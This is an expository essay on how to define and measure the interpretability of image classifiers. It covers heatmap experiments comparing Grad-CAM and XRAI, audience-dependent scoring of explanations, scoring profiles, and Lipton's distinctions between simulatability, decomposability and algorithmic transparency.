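These conditions overlap with the joint definition. Shared meanings correspond to terms, discarding details relates to grain, "every input" is full coverage, and the user is the audience. But the conditions also include successful prediction, which tests understanding. Barbiero and colleagues call prediction essential but not enough, because someone might predict a model's outputs without understanding how it works inside.

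### Whether each dimension is necessary

Every explanation has some terms, some grain and some coverage, so their mere presence can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. What might be necessary is that each one fits the audience and purpose. Suppose the breeder wants to know why one photograph got the label "husky", and the explanation "because of the pointed ears" satisfies her and is true. Changing one thing at a time spoils it:

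| Change | New explanation | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | "Because of channel 1" | She doesn't know what channel 1 is |
| Grain | "Because of the dog" | She already assumed that |
| Coverage | "It usually relies on ears" | This photograph may be an exception |
| Audience | The original, told to a customer who wants to contest the price | It doesn't say what would change the label |

So each dimension seems necessary in this limited sense, but none has to be high. The engineer is satisfied with "channel 1", and "it goes mainly by texture" can be useful even though it is very coarse.

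A familiar word can still fail the condition on terms. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and tested how three models that combine images and text ranked them by redness. The models disagreed in most cases, and the two that compared pictures side by side sometimes changed their answer when the pictures swapped places. Several methods for explaining convolutional networks use models of this kind to find or name concepts, so even a label as simple as "red" could mislead.

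For the model that made the most errors, the researchers matched each picture to the most similar example image in a series already sorted by redness. This put the pictures in perfect order, so the mistakes were not due to missing information.

### Whether the dimensions are sufficient

If these dimensions were enough to define interpretability, two explanations that matched on all of them should be about equally easy to understand. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments that come close to testing this.

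They used 20 photographs of objects in their surroundings (lighthouses and windmills), 20 of indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and 20 of landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They made four versions of each photograph, each showing only the most important 5% of the image and covering the rest in black. Two versions showed the areas that mattered most to a ResNet-152, one according to Grad-CAM and the other according to XRAI, which divides a picture into regions and scores each region using values from Integrated Gradients. The other two versions used data from 25 people in an earlier study. One was based on eye tracking recorded while they classified the photographs, and the other on outlines they drew around the areas they considered most relevant.

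In the first experiment, 24 people saw a label such as "desert" for a second, then one of these fragments, and pressed a key to say whether they matched. Wrong labels could come from any class, so people could often reject a wrong label such as "lighthouse" from the colours alone. For objects, Grad-CAM and XRAI did not differ significantly.

The second experiment, with 24 new people, made the task harder by using only wrong labels of the same type as the correct one, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. In the third experiment, 32 people who had just finished one of the other experiments rated how well each fragment showed its class, from 1 to 10. Müller and colleagues also gave the fragments to the network and recorded how often the correct class was among its top five predictions out of 365 classes.

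| Pictures | Measure | Eye movements | Drawings | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | People's errors | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| | People's rating | 9.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| | Network's top five | 35% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Indoor scenes | People's errors | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| | People's rating | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| | Network's top five | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
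| Landscapes | People's errors | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| | People's rating | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| | Network's top five | 5% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

(The errors are from the second experiment.)

For objects, people made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI. For indoor scenes, they made more errors with XRAI and also took about a third longer (1,292 milliseconds against 976). For landscapes, Grad-CAM's advantage was significant in the first experiment and in the ratings, but not in the second.

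The fragments suggest why. Grad-CAM often marked the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the top, which is easier to recognise. In dining rooms, it tended to mark the dishes on the table. XRAI tended to select single items with clear edges. That worked well for a lighthouse, but in an office it might select a monitor, which looked like a dark square without the desk around it.

Grad-CAM and XRAI matched on nearly every dimension in the joint definition. Both explained a single prediction by showing the same people connected regions that made up 5% of the photograph. Yet one was much easier to recognise than the other, and which one depended on the photograph. In this experiment, most of that difference came from which part of the photograph each explanation showed, which the dimensions leave out.

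A supporter of the definition could reply that the dark square didn't have a grain that "suits the audience". But if "suits" just means that people understand the result, the definition is sufficient only because it is circular, and someone would still have to run the experiment to find out whether the grain suits anyone.

These experiments tested whether people can recognise the evidence they are shown, which is only part of understanding a network. Participants identified what was in a photograph but did not predict what the network would do with another one. The experiments also had no condition without explanations.

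### People and the network as audiences

Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the network largely agreed about Grad-CAM and XRAI but disagreed about the fragments made by humans. People did about equally well with eye movements and drawings, while for objects the network did far better with drawings. They suspect that the scattered blobs left by eye movements confused the network, though people could ignore them. Black masks are also unlike anything in ordinary photographs, which may have affected the network more than people.

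The evidence for agreement is weaker. With 20 photographs of each type, XRAI leads 10 to 6 on objects and Grad-CAM leads 3 to 0 on landscapes. The network recognised no indoor scenes from 5% of the picture. Once Müller and colleagues enlarged the fragments to about a quarter of the picture, the network did best on indoor scenes with XRAI, although people had found XRAI hardest for those scenes at 5%.

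A fragment that lets a network recover its own label may not help a person, and vice versa, which is a reason to define interpretability for people separately from interpretability for networks.

### Whether the dimensions are independent

An explanation can change on one of these dimensions and stay the same on another. For example, La Rosa and Gilpin explained the same unit in a network that distinguishes bird species once with properties of the whole bird, such as its shape, colour and species, and once with parts of birds. Both explanations use named properties and describe the same unit, but one is finer. A third explanation, which could use both vocabularies, matched the unit best, though the separate explanations revealed more about what the unit recognises.

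Making an explanation more fine-grained can introduce new words. Someone who knows "sparrow" may not know "wingbar", so the added detail can change who understands the explanation.

In practice the dimensions restrict each other much more. Wan and colleagues write that the choice of intent, object and presentation largely determines which techniques are feasible. People's scores can also be correlated. For example, Colin and colleagues found that directions that were easier to point to tended to be easier to describe.

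Müller and colleagues' results show another kind of dependence, in which the effect of the method varies with the type of picture. Switching from Grad-CAM to XRAI lowered the error rate by 7.5 percentage points for objects but raised it by 10.2 for indoor scenes. Researchers therefore can't measure the effects of method and picture type separately and add them up.

### Three explanations of one classifier

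An invented example shows what happens when people try to rank explanations on these dimensions. Suppose the insurer that charges more for huskies has three explanations of its classifier, all equally faithful:

| | Heatmap | List of channels | Rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Places in the photograph | Channels | Named parts and backgrounds |
| Grain | 49 cells | 2,048 contributions | 30 conditions |
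| Coverage | One photograph | One photograph | All photographs |

The dimensions in this table do not determine whether one explanation is better than another. More values could add useful detail or clutter, and wide coverage does not help someone with a question about one photograph.

Explanations can be scored once we specify an audience and its purpose. The next table scores each explanation from 0 (useless) to 4 (ideal) on its terms, grain and coverage, in that order. The lowest of the three scores is in bold, and is a sensible overall score if failure on one dimension makes the explanation useless.

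| Audience and purpose | Heatmap | List of channels | Rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder checking one label | 4, 3, 4: **3** | 0, 0, 4: **0** | 3, 2, 2: **2** |
| Engineer repairing the last layer | 1, 1, 3: **1** | 4, 3, 3: **3** | 2, 1, 2: **1** |
| Auditor looking for unfair effects of backgrounds | 3, 3, 0: **0** | 0, 0, 0: **0** | 4, 3, 3: **3** |

Each explanation scores highest for a different person. Averaged over all three people, the bold numbers are 2 for the rule set, 1.3 for the heatmap and 1 for the list of channels. But with ten breeders, one engineer and one auditor, the heatmap would average 2.6 and the rule set 2. With five engineers, one breeder and one auditor, the list of channels would have the highest average.

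How the auditor combines the scores also matters. If she averaged the heatmap's three scores instead of taking the lowest, the heatmap would get a respectable 2, even though she can learn almost nothing about unfair patterns from one photograph.

### One overall score

Many researchers would still like a single number for interpretability, because it would help a hospital, for example, choose between two systems. Samek and colleagues suggested the file size of a heatmap, but they also say that human interpretability is hard to define in general. A better candidate is how often people correctly predict the network's output, because measuring it involves people.

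A proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim offers a way to test whether one number could be enough. They imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and in each cell how well people did the task with that method. A program could then look for a few hidden factors that account for the whole table. If there were only one factor, each cell would be a product,

performance = (ease of the task) × (quality of the method),

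and every row would put the methods in the same order. In Müller and colleagues' second experiment, people were right 85.0% of the time with Grad-CAM and 92.5% with XRAI for objects, but 94.0% and 83.8% for indoor scenes. The order changes, so no single number for each method could produce these results.

Filling in the full table would take a lot of work, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application. But even this small part of it rules out a universal score for heatmap methods.

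Barbiero and colleagues disagree with the textbook author Kevin Murphy, who holds that there will never be a universal mathematical definition of interpretability. They argue that a definition can be universal and still take the user into account, since three of their four conditions refer to a particular person. That seems right. The formula for body mass index, for example, is the same for everyone but gives each person a different result. Their argument supports using one scoring method for every network, but the same network could still score differently for different users. A single number could be quite reasonable once the hospital had specified its staff, their task and the kind of images they see.

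### A profile of scores

A profile reports the scores separately and leaves it to the user to weigh them. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose one with five tiers, each requiring stronger evidence than the last, and a card on which developers document the results:

1. The model is accurate, the explanation reflects how it works, and the information is useful to specific people for a specific task.
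2. Independent experts review the explanations, in a format they know and an amount they can manage.
3. The explanations stay stable under small changes, and different groups understand the words in them the same way. ("Bias" means one thing to a statistician and another to a regulator.)
4. The method works across dozens of varied tasks, including some where the right answer is known.
5. The explanation leads to a new prediction or action that later succeeds in the real world.

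Their main example is a method for finding interactions between genes. In a study of heart disease, biologists reviewed the method's findings mixed with middling and random ones, without knowing which were which. Colin and colleagues used heatmaps unrelated to the network for a similar purpose. Such controls are valuable because a plausible explanation can persuade experts even when it is wrong.

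The example is a weaker test of the tiers because Sanchez and Yu say this method inspired them. Few explanations of image classifiers would reach the fourth tier, because most experiments with people use only a handful of tasks. The fifth tier also measures something other than understanding, since an explanation can be useful without teaching anyone how the network works.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* contains a different kind of profile, a table that rates dozens of methods on three formal conditions: the model's concepts match the user's, its output depends only on those concepts, and it combines them in ways the user can follow. ProtoPNet, the network that compares parts of photographs, meets the last two by design and can meet the first with extra work. Yet people who saw simplified ProtoPNet explanations in the HIVE experiments accepted more than half of its wrong predictions.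 High ratings therefore can't replace testing with people, at least when the ratings are based on a method's design.

A profile can sometimes settle the choice between methods, although profiles are usually criticised for avoiding it. When Zhang, Madumal and colleagues compared ways of finding concepts, non-negative factorisation was more faithful than clustering and at least as easy to understand, so it was the better choice regardless of how someone weighed faithfulness against ease of understanding. When no method is best on every dimension, as in the insurer's case, the profile shows what the choice depends on, which can't be seen from a single number.

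### Several things under one name

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and that the word covers several distinct ideas. He first separates transparency, or how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which provides useful information about a model without necessarily showing how it works. He then divides transparency into three:

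- *Simulatability*: a person can go through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution.

A model can be simulatable without being decomposable, or the reverse. The last step of the toy network is simulatable, since anyone can work out 3 × 1 − 1 × 1, but not decomposable, because nobody knows what the channels mean. ERIC's rule set for traffic signs might be decomposable if every filter had the right label, but it is too long for anyone to keep in mind. Lipton accordingly denies that rules, decision trees or linear models are inherently interpretable, and says that large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

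A reader who sees only one weight can draw the wrong conclusion from it, even when its meaning is obvious. In one of Lipton's examples, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Zhong gives some support to Lipton's view by defining interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive meaningful understanding from "an event, representation, model, or account". Someone could understand an account of a network, such as a rule set, without understanding the network itself. People could avoid many arguments about whether a network is interpretable by saying whether they mean the network or an account of it.

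Lipton's distinctions are compatible with a general definition of interpretability based on human understanding. Simulatability and decomposability are both ways for someone to understand a model, and a post-hoc explanation is an attempt to help someone understand part of what it does. But the distinctions show that "understand the network" is too vague to test until somebody says what the person should be able to do.

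Algorithmic transparency fits this common core least well. Suppose an engineer trains a classifier that just adds up weighted pixels, using a procedure she can prove will find the single best set of weights. She understands the training completely, but she could still look at the 150,528 weights for "husky" and not know whether they respond to the ears or the snow.
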